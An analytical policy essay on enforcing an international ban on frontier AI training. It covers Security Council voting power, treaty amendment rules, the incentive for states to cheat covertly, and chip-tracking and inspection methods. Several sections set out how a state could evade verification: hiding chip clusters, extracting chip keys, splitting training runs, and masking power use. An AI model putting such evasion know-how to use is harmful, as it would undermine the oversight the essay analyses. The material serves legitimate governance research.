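Snapback also had weaknesses that would matter in an AI ban. The participants disagreed about who could use it. When the United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most of the Council replied that it no longer had the right. In 2025 Russia and China called the European move invalid and refused to recognize the restored sanctions. The sanctions also didn't restore inspectors' access. At the end of 2025, inspectors still hadn't returned to the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

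The method also relied on penalties that the Council had already approved between 2006 and 2010. Members of an AI ban would have to agree on penalties in advance, while they were still on good terms. They might agree to suspend a state's permission to train models 30 days after that state refused an inspection, unless the council voted to restore it. If A refused, B could veto the restoration. But the suspension wouldn't turn off the chips at A's site, where A needs only a few days to reach the training limit. Iran was also a much easier target than A would be, since it had no veto and depended on trade with the countries that wanted to punish it.

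### How much power each vote gives

Counting votes understates the permanent members' power on the Security Council. A better measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. If the members of a council declare their support for a proposal one at a time, in random order, a member's index is the chance that its support turns the proposal from losing to winning.

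On the Security Council, an elected member can be decisive only if it is the ninth to declare and all five permanent members are among the eight before it. Its chance of being ninth is 1 in 15. There are 3,003 ways to choose the eight earlier members from the other 14. In 84 of these, the eight consist of all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. The elected member's share is therefore:

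(1/15) × (84/3,003) ≈ 0.19 per cent

The ten elected members together have about 1.9 per cent of the voting power. The five permanent members have the remaining 98.1 per cent, or 19.6 per cent each, about 105 times an elected member's share.

The result depends on how power is measured. The Banzhaf index, a common alternative, counts how many of the possible winning coalitions would lose if a given member left. On that measure the permanent members have about 83 per cent of the power. Both indices ignore alliances and pressure outside the meeting room, but both give the elected members far less influence than their two-thirds of the seats suggests.

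In the book's treaty, each member of the 15-seat council would have the same voting power, about 6.7 per cent, so the five permanent members would have a third between them. The November agreement would formally be even more unequal than the Security Council, because the United States and China would each have 50 per cent of the voting power and every other party would have none.

A two-member council is, however, less likely than a larger one to deadlock over an inspection of somebody else. Suppose each member independently objects to a proposed inspection with probability *p*. Under consensus, all *n* members must agree, so the chance of deadlock is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises quickly as the council grows.

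| Members who must all agree | Deadlock if each has a 2% chance of objecting | Deadlock if each has a 10% chance of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 15 | 26% | 79% |
| 51 | 64% | 99.5% |

With majority voting, 15 members who each had a 10 per cent chance of objecting would block an inspection about once in 30,000 attempts. Real governments don't decide independently, so none of these figures is a forecast. If allies tend to object to the same inspections, deadlock under consensus is less common than the table suggests, and blocking by a majority is much more common than once in 30,000.

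The formula is also of little use when the suspect is a council member. A guilty member objects almost every time, so an inspection will probably fail whether the council has two members or 50. The council's size matters most when the suspect is not a member.

This is a problem for the November agreement's plan to expand its council. Scher and colleagues expect that other countries with great power or special leverage over AI might join. If consensus remained the rule, each new member could block inspections of any country, including itself. A country that supplied essential chip-making equipment, for example, might demand a seat in return for cooperating, and the seat would come with a procedural exemption.

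### Who can change the voting rules

A fair voting rule doesn't protect anyone for long if the powerful members can rewrite it. The United States and China can amend the November agreement by themselves, including its rules on inspections. Under the book's treaty, one-third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the executive council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

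Any country could therefore stop the United States and China from giving themselves an exemption, but it could also block a useful amendment. If each of 190 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would fail about 85 per cent of the time. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties have a similar rule, under which one negative vote defeats an amendment.

To avoid paralysis, the book's treaty lets a majority of the council change technical details, including the compute limits, without an amendment. Eight governments could therefore raise the amount of training allowed everywhere. The treaty would be safer if loosening a limit took more votes than tightening it, but neither draft requires this.

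The Security Council shows how hard it is to remove a veto once a treaty has granted it. Amending the UN Charter requires approval by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block an amendment that would end its own veto.

### Would great powers join without a veto?

The usual argument for a veto is that great powers won't join without one. At the 1945 conference that founded the United Nations, smaller countries attacked the veto as unfair. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, ripped up his copy of the Charter as he told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. The smaller countries gave in. A year later, Baruch proposed that no country be able to veto punishments for nuclear violations, and the Soviet Union refused.

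The chemical weapons ban is the best counterexample, since all five permanent members joined it without a veto over inspections. But they valued chemical weapons much less than they now value AI. It is also unclear whether a great power would let inspectors in, given the American right of refusal and the fact that no challenge inspection took place in the treaty's first 25 years.

The 1987 missile treaty is more encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union could each inspect the other without a council's permission. Each had a quota of short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, and used it. The visits covered only sites listed in the treaty, so they set no precedent for searching a secret laboratory. But they show that two hostile great powers can give up the right to refuse an inspection, provided that each gets the same right to inspect the other.

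The November agreement could adopt this principle with a small change. It already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Its drafters could guarantee some of these, so that B could make, say, five visits to A each year unless both governments agreed to cancel them. A would lose its veto but gain five visits to B. The limit would prevent constant harassment, and a rule like the one for chemical weapons could let A cover equipment unrelated to AI. A might still refuse to sign, especially if it thought it had more secrets than B, but B would at least find out before giving up its own AI projects.

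A quota for the two leading powers wouldn't help if they agreed not to inspect each other. Other countries would also need a right to request inspections, as every party has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China would probably object that dozens of governments could then demand access to their military laboratories. As a compromise, an inspection could go ahead without a council vote if, say, ten countries from at least three regions requested it. It would be hard to get ten governments to join a frivolous request, and the two powers couldn't stop a serious one without openly breaking the agreement.

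## Why does wide compliance make secret cheating more valuable?

The more widely an AI ban is obeyed, the more anyone gains by secretly breaking it. While ten countries are training frontier models, an eleventh that trains one in secret gains little, because the others have similar models. If all ten stop, the secret model could be the best in the world for years. A strong enforcer has the best chance of gaining this advantage.

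Nuclear strategists faced this problem decades ago when they asked what would happen if every country promised to give up nuclear weapons and one lied.

### Hidden bombs in a disarmed world

The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling took up the question in a 1962 article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament. Countries that had scrapped their weapons would still know how to build them, so each would still have to deter the others from rearming. He returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), after several former American officials began campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons. He pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower might make a government doubt that it could hide some.

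A few hidden bombs would give their owner a nuclear monopoly in a disarmed world, though they would have made no difference in the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Schelling thought the first government to rearm might bomb its enemies' nuclear plants, or threaten to, and demand surrender. He wrote that "it would be a nervous world," because every former nuclear power would know this and keep plans to rebuild its weapons at short notice, along with a list of foreign plants to attack first.

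The political scientist Charles Glaser argued against complete disarmament in 2008. Sceptics like him stress how much inspectors could miss. In the early 1990s, American estimates of the Russian stockpile could have been wrong by 5,000 warheads. A 5 per cent error in the records of bomb material would have been enough to hide material for about 5,000 weapons in Russia or the United States, 100 in Britain, France or China, and five in India or Israel. Even if nobody hid anything, each government would need to know that it could rebuild as fast as its rivals, that it would notice quickly if they started, and that its own plants would survive an attack.

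Some supporters of abolition reply that these doubts would help to keep the peace, because a government tempted to cheat couldn't be sure that its rival hadn't kept a few bombs too. The doubts would probably restrain a cautious government, but a frightened one is unlikely to risk its survival by assuming that its rival is cautious.

*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009), a direct reply to Schelling, disputes how much a cheater would gain. A few bombs can destroy cities, but Bollfrass argues that destroying cities has never won wars. General Sherman burned Atlanta in the American Civil War, yet the fighting ended only when Union forces had surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass also thinks that governments would have disarmed only if they had already accepted that destroying cities doesn't win wars, and that they would have prepared a swift conventional response to any violation.

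That may describe the governments that sign the treaty, but their successors might think differently. Bollfrass adds, as reassurance, that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter. But this should worry anyone concerned about enforcers, because those two countries are also among the hardest to punish.

Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, calculates that a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war adds up to more than 50 per cent after 69 years, so he thinks Russia and the United States should ideally abandon all their weapons. But they can't reliably commit not to rearm during a conflict, and a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. He suggests they each keep about 200 warheads.

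If each side has 200 warheads, ten hidden ones hardly matter. Strategists had been thinking this way since about 1960, when Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization*, described a new approach to arms control that aimed to strengthen the ability to retaliate. How many warheads are enough is disputed. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, relay a warning that arsenals below about 500 could become unstable if missile defences keep improving, because a country with such defences might hope to strike first and shoot down whatever survived.

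When the great powers comply, countries outside the deal also have more to gain from building what it bans. CSBA, an American defence think tank, argues that deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could make new countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A dozen bombs give a country far more power when no other country has any than when others have thousands.

### The arithmetic of cheating

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a government cheats whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. Let *d* be the chance that others detect the project in time to stop it, *s* the chance that an undetected project succeeds, *G* the value of success and *L* the penalty for getting caught. Cheating pays if:

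(1 − *d*) × *s* × *G* > *d* × *L*

The left side is the chance of escaping detection, times the chance that the project works, times the gain. The right side is the chance of detection times the penalty. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of detection that deters the government:

*d* = *sG* / (*sG* + *L*)

Suppose an undetected project has a 20 per cent chance of success and the penalty is 50. (The units are arbitrary, because only the ratio of gain to penalty matters.) While rivals are still training their own models, a secret one might be worth 10. Then *sG* is 2, and inspectors need only a 2 in 52 chance of catching the project, or about 4 per cent, to deter it. If the gain rises to 100 once the rivals stop, inspectors need a 20 in 70 chance, or about 29 per cent. The rivals' compliance makes the required chance of detection about seven times as high.

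An enforcer can often soften its own punishment. It might veto a finding against itself, delay sanctions or persuade its allies to call the project defensive. If that cuts the penalty from 50 to 5, deterring it from cheating requires an 80 per cent chance of detection.

| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals still training | 10 | 50 | 4% |
| Rivals stopped | 100 | 50 | 29% |
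| Rivals stopped, and the cheat is an enforcer that softens its penalty | 100 | 5 | 80% |
| Rivals stopped, and the penalty rises with the gain | 100 | 500 | 4% |

Suppose the real chance of detection is 30 per cent. An ordinary member that cheats expects to gain 14 (0.7 × 20) and lose 15 (0.3 × 50), so it narrowly prefers to comply. The enforcer also expects to gain 14 but to lose only 1.5. Inspections could therefore deter every ordinary member and still leave the enforcer with a strong incentive to cheat.

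The last row of the table is the best answer to Schelling's pessimism. If the penalty for cheating rises as fast as the gain, wide compliance makes cheating no more attractive. There is some reason to expect this. Today many governments would rather live with one more nuclear state than go to war to prevent it. If they had all disarmed, a single violator would threaten every one of them, and they would be much more willing to use force. The same could hold for AI, but the threat of force is most believable against a weak country. A coalition might bomb a small state's data centre, but it would be much more reluctant to bomb one in a country with nuclear missiles.

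All these values are invented. Reppy and Kelleher complain that simple models of deterrence offer "seeming precision" and ignore the biases and emotions of the people who make the decisions. The formula also treats a government as one person. The scientists who lobbied for the Soviet biological weapons programme gained research funding (*G*) but would not have borne most of the penalty (*L*). The percentages therefore shouldn't guide inspection policy, but it is much harder to dispute that a larger prize and a softer penalty both call for better detection.

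### One hundred thousand hidden chips

People debating how strict an AI ban should be have already raised the difference between the first two rows of the table. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies keep training models under American and Chinese supervision. The scenario also includes a much longer halt, Plan S, which a reply in the discussion of the project's announcement calls a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

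One reader asked why governments with the will to carry out Plan A wouldn't go further and dismantle the chip industry. They could destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and lithography machines used to make them, and disperse the engineers. Someone replying for the scenario's side conceded that this might work as well as Plan A or better, but said hidden chips would be a problem. A covert project with about 100,000 of them might give its owner a large advantage after a shutdown, whereas under Plan A the advantage would be small because everyone else would be advancing too.

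The reply describes a scenario set in 2040, after such a shutdown. The economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, and talks on how to restart AI safely are making no progress. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient as those of 2030. It is a few years away from automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. The reply presents all this tentatively and says it isn't obvious which way things would go.

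Hidden chips account for a larger share of the world's AI research when lawful developers comply with a ban. If lawful developers were using 10 million chips, 100,000 hidden ones would add 1 per cent. If lawful developers had stopped, those 100,000 would be doing all the world's frontier training, however much or little that was.

Plan A has its own weakness, because it requires companies to publish their research. A covert project could read the latest methods, which would raise its chance of success. Suppose that chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent while the gain stays at 10. Deterring the project would then require a 9 per cent chance of detection, up from 4 per cent but still far below the 29 per cent needed after a full stop. On these numbers, giving everyone access to good AI protects against a monopoly better than keeping research from cheats does.

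Plan A gets this protection by letting AI keep improving, which MIRI considers far more dangerous than a monopoly. The comparison also leaves out that a shutdown makes cheating harder. Chips break down, and a government that had helped destroy the world's chip factories would struggle to replace its chips without secretly building another factory.

### What if the builder expects to die?

MIRI's answer to the whole problem is that the gain, *G*, is negative. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, calls developing superintelligence "a race to suicide". A negative *G* makes the left side of the inequality negative, so no detection is needed.

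According to that page, people who expect countries to defect are imagining leaders who misunderstand the odds. Such a leader might see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The page accepts that somebody might be reckless enough to take that bet, but puts the real chance of disaster far higher.

Even the 95 per cent bet is a bad one for most people. If success is worth 100 and human extinction costs *D*, the expected value of a working superintelligence is:

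0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × *D*

This falls to zero when *D* is 1,900, so a leader would refuse the bet if everyone's death seemed more than 19 times as bad as a monopoly seemed good. Most people would presumably set the ratio much higher. If the chance of disaster were 50 per cent, a leader would refuse if extinction seemed even slightly worse than the monopoly seemed good. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore deter cheating more than a large improvement in inspections would.

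But each government has to be persuaded separately and stay persuaded. A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario considers what would happen if researchers found a very efficient method for building superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments had it. Either could use it without the other finding out. The agreement would then last only if each government independently chose not to use the method, knowing that the other might. The commenter calls this possible but a "significantly higher bar" than the belief needed to make the agreement.

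For the weaker systems that a ban on large training runs would also catch, *G* is still positive and perhaps very large.

The suicide argument may never convince some leaders, so its proponents also want strict monitoring and, if necessary, military force. They expect an alliance of alarmed great powers to frighten an unconvinced leader into compliance. This is plausible if the leader runs a middling country. If the leader runs a great power, the alliance lacks one of its strongest potential members and has to frighten that country instead.

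### Does compliance make cheats easier to catch?

So far we have held the chance of detection fixed while the prize grew. In practice, wide compliance should make a covert project more conspicuous. A building with 10,000 AI chips is one of many when every large country is training frontier models, but once most of the others have closed, its continued power use will attract attention.

This effect could outweigh the larger gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors can search 20 suspicious sites a year in one country, the limit on challenge inspections in MIRI's November agreement. If 500 sites look capable of frontier training and the inspectors choose at random, they have a 4 per cent chance of reaching the illegal one within the year. That is barely enough to deter cheating when the gain is 10. If the ban closes all but 50 sites, the chance rises to 40 per cent, well above the 29 per cent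 needed when the gain is 100. Real inspectors would have intelligence to guide them, and a real cheater might finish in weeks, so actual chances of detection could be very different.

Game theorists have studied this contest since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over nuclear tests. In an inspection game, the inspector is also a player and decides how often to inspect. Suppose each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always exposes a cheat, and that a successful covert project harms other countries as much as it benefits its owner. An attempt that nobody stops then harms those countries by 2 on average while rivals are active (20 per cent of 10), and by 20 once rivals have stopped.

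While rivals are active, inspecting is worthwhile for the other countries if the chance of cheating is above 50 per cent. After rivals stop, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the suspect cheats at these same rates, and inspections rise from 4 per cent of occasions to 29 per cent after rivals stop. The larger prize leads to less cheating because the other countries have more to lose and watch more closely.

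Nobody should take the 50 per cent literally, but the logic is sound, and it shows that a crime can become more valuable without becoming more common. This requires an inspector who is free to look more often. If A can veto inspections of its own sites, B's greater alarm doesn't lead to more visits. A still gains more from cheating as the rest of the world complies, while its chance of being caught stays roughly the same. Compliance may therefore make an AI ban more secure against cheating by ordinary members but more vulnerable to cheating by its enforcers.

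People inside the project could change the odds too. An engineer who grew up with a ban that everyone respects may be more willing to report a violation. Schelling thought whistle-blowers were the main obstacle to hiding bomb material. But Reppy and Kelleher warn that a secret weapons effort also creates institutions that will defend it. Vigilance outside the project may fade as well. After 20 years without a known violation, a parliament looking for savings would probably consider cutting the inspectorate's budget.

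### When fear of cheating causes cheating

In Schelling's disarmed world, even governments that didn't want a monopoly would cheat as a precaution against each other. He thought a "responsible" government would make sure it had bomb material available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

To see how strong this motive might be in the model, suppose A has no interest in dominating anyone and so gains nothing from a monopoly. But A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has a covert project that will succeed, and it values protection from B's AI model at 300. A successful project of its own would then be worth 60 to A (0.2 × 300), and deterring A would take a 19 per cent chance of detection. If B could prove its innocence, A would have no reason to cheat. Inspections are therefore useful even when they find nothing, and a state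 that blocks them may push its rival into the violation it fears. The false briefings about American cheating gave Soviet biological weapons staff a similar reason to carry on.

Two frightened cheats would also be more dangerous than one. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford and MIRI, explored a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can speed up by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level works out as:

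safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 1 equals the progress a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The formula is derived from the point at which the second team would stop trying to catch up. To overtake the leader, the second team must be less safe by at least the size of the lead, and at some point that risk outweighs the benefit of winning. With enmity at 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while a leader with a lead of 1 can be completely safe without being overtaken.

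If everyone else stopped, a lone cheat would have an enormous lead and could take its time over safety, which makes cheating even more attractive. Two covert projects that learned of each other would have small leads and strong enmity, and both would be tempted to cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, so a leak revealing how close two hidden projects are could lead both to race recklessly. They assume, however, that precautions work if a team takes enough of them. MIRI doubts this for superintelligence, and if MIRI is right, a long lead wouldn't protect the lone cheat.

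One remedy from the nuclear debate is to agree in advance on what everyone else may do after a violation. A Brookings paper (2012) is open to abolition but treats clear rules for how the major powers might rearm if somebody cheated as essential. Schelling suggested a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would build small deterrent forces while disarmament inspectors kept watching. The AI equivalent would let other members train models up to the violator's level, under supervision, as soon as a violation was discovered. The violator's monopoly would be shorter and so worth less, and frightened governments would have less reason to start a covert project as insurance.

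Such a rule would be a terrible response to an attempt at superintelligence, because it would start the race the ban was meant to prevent. It makes more sense for weaker systems that governments can expect to control, because a second owner would restrain the first.

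## Could a state that controls the chip supply hide frontier training?

A state that controls the chip supply could probably hide enough training to break a ban, though hiding a project as large as today's biggest would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Getting the chips is the main obstacle for most countries, but a much smaller one for a state with chip designers or factories on its territory.

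At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 5,000 H100s would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the frontier, would take them about 19 months. A government that wanted to finish sooner would need many more chips, and a larger stock is harder to hide.

### Who could divert chips

No country makes the best AI chips alone. The table shows the main companies at each step of production and their home governments. High-bandwidth memory, in the last row, sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling.

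| Step | Main companies | Home governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia; Huawei | United States; China |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Taiwan; also South Korea, the United States and China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

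According to MIRI's 2025 figures, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to manufacture most AI chips.

The United States has more AI chips on its soil than any other country, and it could leave some out of its declaration before a ban's first count without help from abroad. Diverting new chips would be riskier, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers have their own records of what they shipped. An inspector could compare those records with the number of chips in declared American data centres and ask about any gap. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so the records may not be fully independent evidence. TSMC also began making Nvidia processors in Arizona in 2025, which puts some of the factory records under American jurisdiction.

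China has fewer chips to divert, but it would need fewer partners to divert them. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, so no foreign company has its own count of the processors. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. At that time the Chinese industry still depended on imported lithography machines and foreign memory. Outsiders can count those imports but can only roughly estimate chip output from them.

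The other suppliers would find it harder to act alone. Taiwan could withhold processors, but it would need American designs and mostly Korean memory to turn them into useful AI chips. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines but has no comparable factories to put them in. South Korea comes closest to a complete industry, since Samsung makes both processors and memory, but it buys its most advanced machines from ASML.

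### What the verification studies assume

Scher and Thiergart, who study how to verify an AI agreement at MIRI, consider the possibility that states would spend billions of dollars on forbidden AI and perhaps billions more on defeating inspections. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a conspiracy in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all help their government deceive an outside inspector. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A's classified site, with 10,000 chips, is large enough to fall within that scope but might finish its work too soon to qualify.

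In an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods may quickly make small amounts of computing power dangerous.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
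- A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

The most recent of these studies, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on AI research and ranks secret data centres as the hardest problem.

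In all this work, one party tries to show that it is complying and another checks. An enforcer may be involved in both. Its companies may have designed the chips under inspection, its engineers may build the monitoring equipment, and its officials may help choose which sites to visit. The estimates in the table below therefore apply best to an ordinary member. Most of the development times are rough guesses that Scher and Thiergart made in 2024, assuming a serious effort by governments.

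| Method | What it observes | What it could catch | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | New chips and their owners | Diversions larger than the errors in the records | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Missing chips, if their security holds | 2–4 years |
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Single sites with more than about 50,000 chips | Under a year |
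| Electricity data | Large, steady power use | Sites that need far more than 6 megawatts | Available where utilities cooperate |
| Limits on traffic between chips | Connections inside declared sites | Large training runs at those sites | 1–2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Whether chips did what their owner claims | Large training runs at declared sites | 1–6 years |
| Tracking researchers | Where known experts work | Projects that need those experts | Under a year |
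| Interviews, whistleblowers and espionage | What people know, write and buy | Any size, but unreliably | Available now |

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras in these factories, count components at each stage of production and check that defective parts are properly disposed of. The inspectors would then record who received the chips and inspect random samples in person until the owners scrapped them.

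The records would have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. The 10,000 chips at A's site would be 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of that, so an error of 1 per cent in the records could conceal the whole cluster. Small errors matter less in a country that imports 20,000 chips a year, where 1 per cent is 200 chips.

Chips sold before the ban are a bigger problem, because nobody kept a central record of them. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the chips' history from company declarations, sales documents and searches. An enforcer's own officials would probably do much of this work in its territory.

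Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would prove that the chip was near the server that sent the signal. The chip would sign each answer with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place, so the method depends on protecting the key from the government that has the chip.

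That is difficult even when the designer is honest. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If A's companies designed the chips, B would also have to worry about deliberate weaknesses. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

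Tampering with a chip design would at least create witnesses. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing said that altering an existing design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. A government could order the employees involved to keep quiet, but there would be more people who might disclose the tampering anyway.

### Looking for buildings and power

Satellites can follow the construction of a large data centre but are less useful for finding a medium-sized one. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart consider that too little power to identify a secret site by. A's 10,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts.

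*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Both figures are probably undercounts. An AI cluster that uses between 0.1 and 10 megawatts is also easy to confuse with a hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or any other site that draws steady power day and night.

Cooling equipment could also give away a hidden data centre, since some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, and the equipment for it may look different from an ordinary data centre's. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would expose a determined state, particularly as some powerful chips can use air cooling. Chips have also been getting more efficient, with computing per watt rising by about 1.6 times a year. After three more years at that rate, work that now takes 6 megawatts would take about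 1.5. A ban that stopped chip development would end these gains, unless the enforcer secretly kept developing chips.

A project with many more chips could still avoid using one enormous site if it could split the training of a single model across several. Google has already trained Gemini models across multiple data centres. Scher and Thiergart discuss splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites, and argue that a government could easily afford it even if training cost 30 per cent more. It is uncertain how well this would work at the largest scale, and more sites would require more staff and deliveries.

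A state could also try to hide training underground or underwater. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity that cameras can't. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether underwater data centres could work at the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building them, so a government that hired one would risk a leak from the company's staff.

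An enforcer may not need anything so exotic. A already has military bases and weapons laboratories that use a lot of electricity and that everyone expects to be secret. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres at sensitive military sites for this reason, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible, but A's existing laboratories would still be there after it signed.

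Electricity data comes from utilities, and A's government can tell its utilities not to cooperate with foreigners. American law also lets the government restrict what American satellite companies photograph, for reasons of national security. B has its own satellites and could watch A's site for years, but a small country that buys its pictures from companies in A might not be able to.

### Checking declared data centres

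If A declares its site, B still has to find out what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power but give little reliable detail about the computations. Inspectors need A's cooperation to get that detail.

One way to check for hidden training is to repeat some of the declared work. The data centre's operator declares what the chips have been doing and saves copies of its models at various stages. Inspectors choose stretches at random, repeat them in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result. Power meters and other sensors help them estimate how much computing the site has done in total. If the declared work accounts for almost all of it, too little remains for a large secret run.

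A simpler method is to restrict traffic between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange corrections to its internal numbers. Chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups, which exchange little more than text with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between them. Inspectors could check the wiring and install cameras without seeing any code. This limit would work less well if developers learned to train over slow connections.

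Inspectors could also try to recognize training from its power use alone, but a government willing to waste some computing capacity could probably fool them.

All measurements from outside the chip have a margin of error, and this favours the countries with the most chips. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the computing at declared sites. In a country with 50,000 H100s, the remaining 1 per cent equals 500 chips, which would take about two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In a country with 2 million, it equals 20,000 chips, which would take about a day and a half. The unaccounted-for capacity might be scattered over many sites and hard to combine, but the same instruments are still a much weaker check on a large country than on a small one.

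A's claim that it is simulating weapons makes inspection harder still. In the trusted data centre that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the other side controls what information leaves the building. A would have to load its weapons code onto B's machines, and might refuse even if it were innocent. Limits on traffic between chips would reveal less about A's work. But large physics simulations, like AI training, need fast connections between chips, so A could object, perhaps truthfully, that the limits would ruin legitimate work.

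Most of this technology is untested. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), tamper-resistant devices that would monitor or restrict AI chips. The grants would buy about 137 H100 chips at the price they give.

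### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find an undeclared project, partly because AI research leaves little physical evidence. About half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and those are easier to detect.

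The number of people who can do this research is also small. According to MIRI, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. One MIRI researcher guesses that if the best 500 stopped, frontier AI methods would improve at about a third of the current rate. A capable intelligence service could keep track of 500 people.

An outsider would have more trouble finding out what AI experts did at work. An enforcer can offer them legitimate secret jobs, such as testing foreign models or designing inspection equipment, and an outsider might not notice if some of them did something else. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under a ban on AI research everyone would stop publishing, so a lack of papers would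 no longer be suspicious.

Criminal penalties would deter many researchers. Scher informally expects them to help cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. But people in a state project would have little to fear from the law, because the government running the project would also decide whom to prosecute.

Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as they already can at chemical sites. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. This is reasonable if the suspect is a company, but few people would accuse their government in front of its representative. Lie detectors wouldn't solve this problem, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable.

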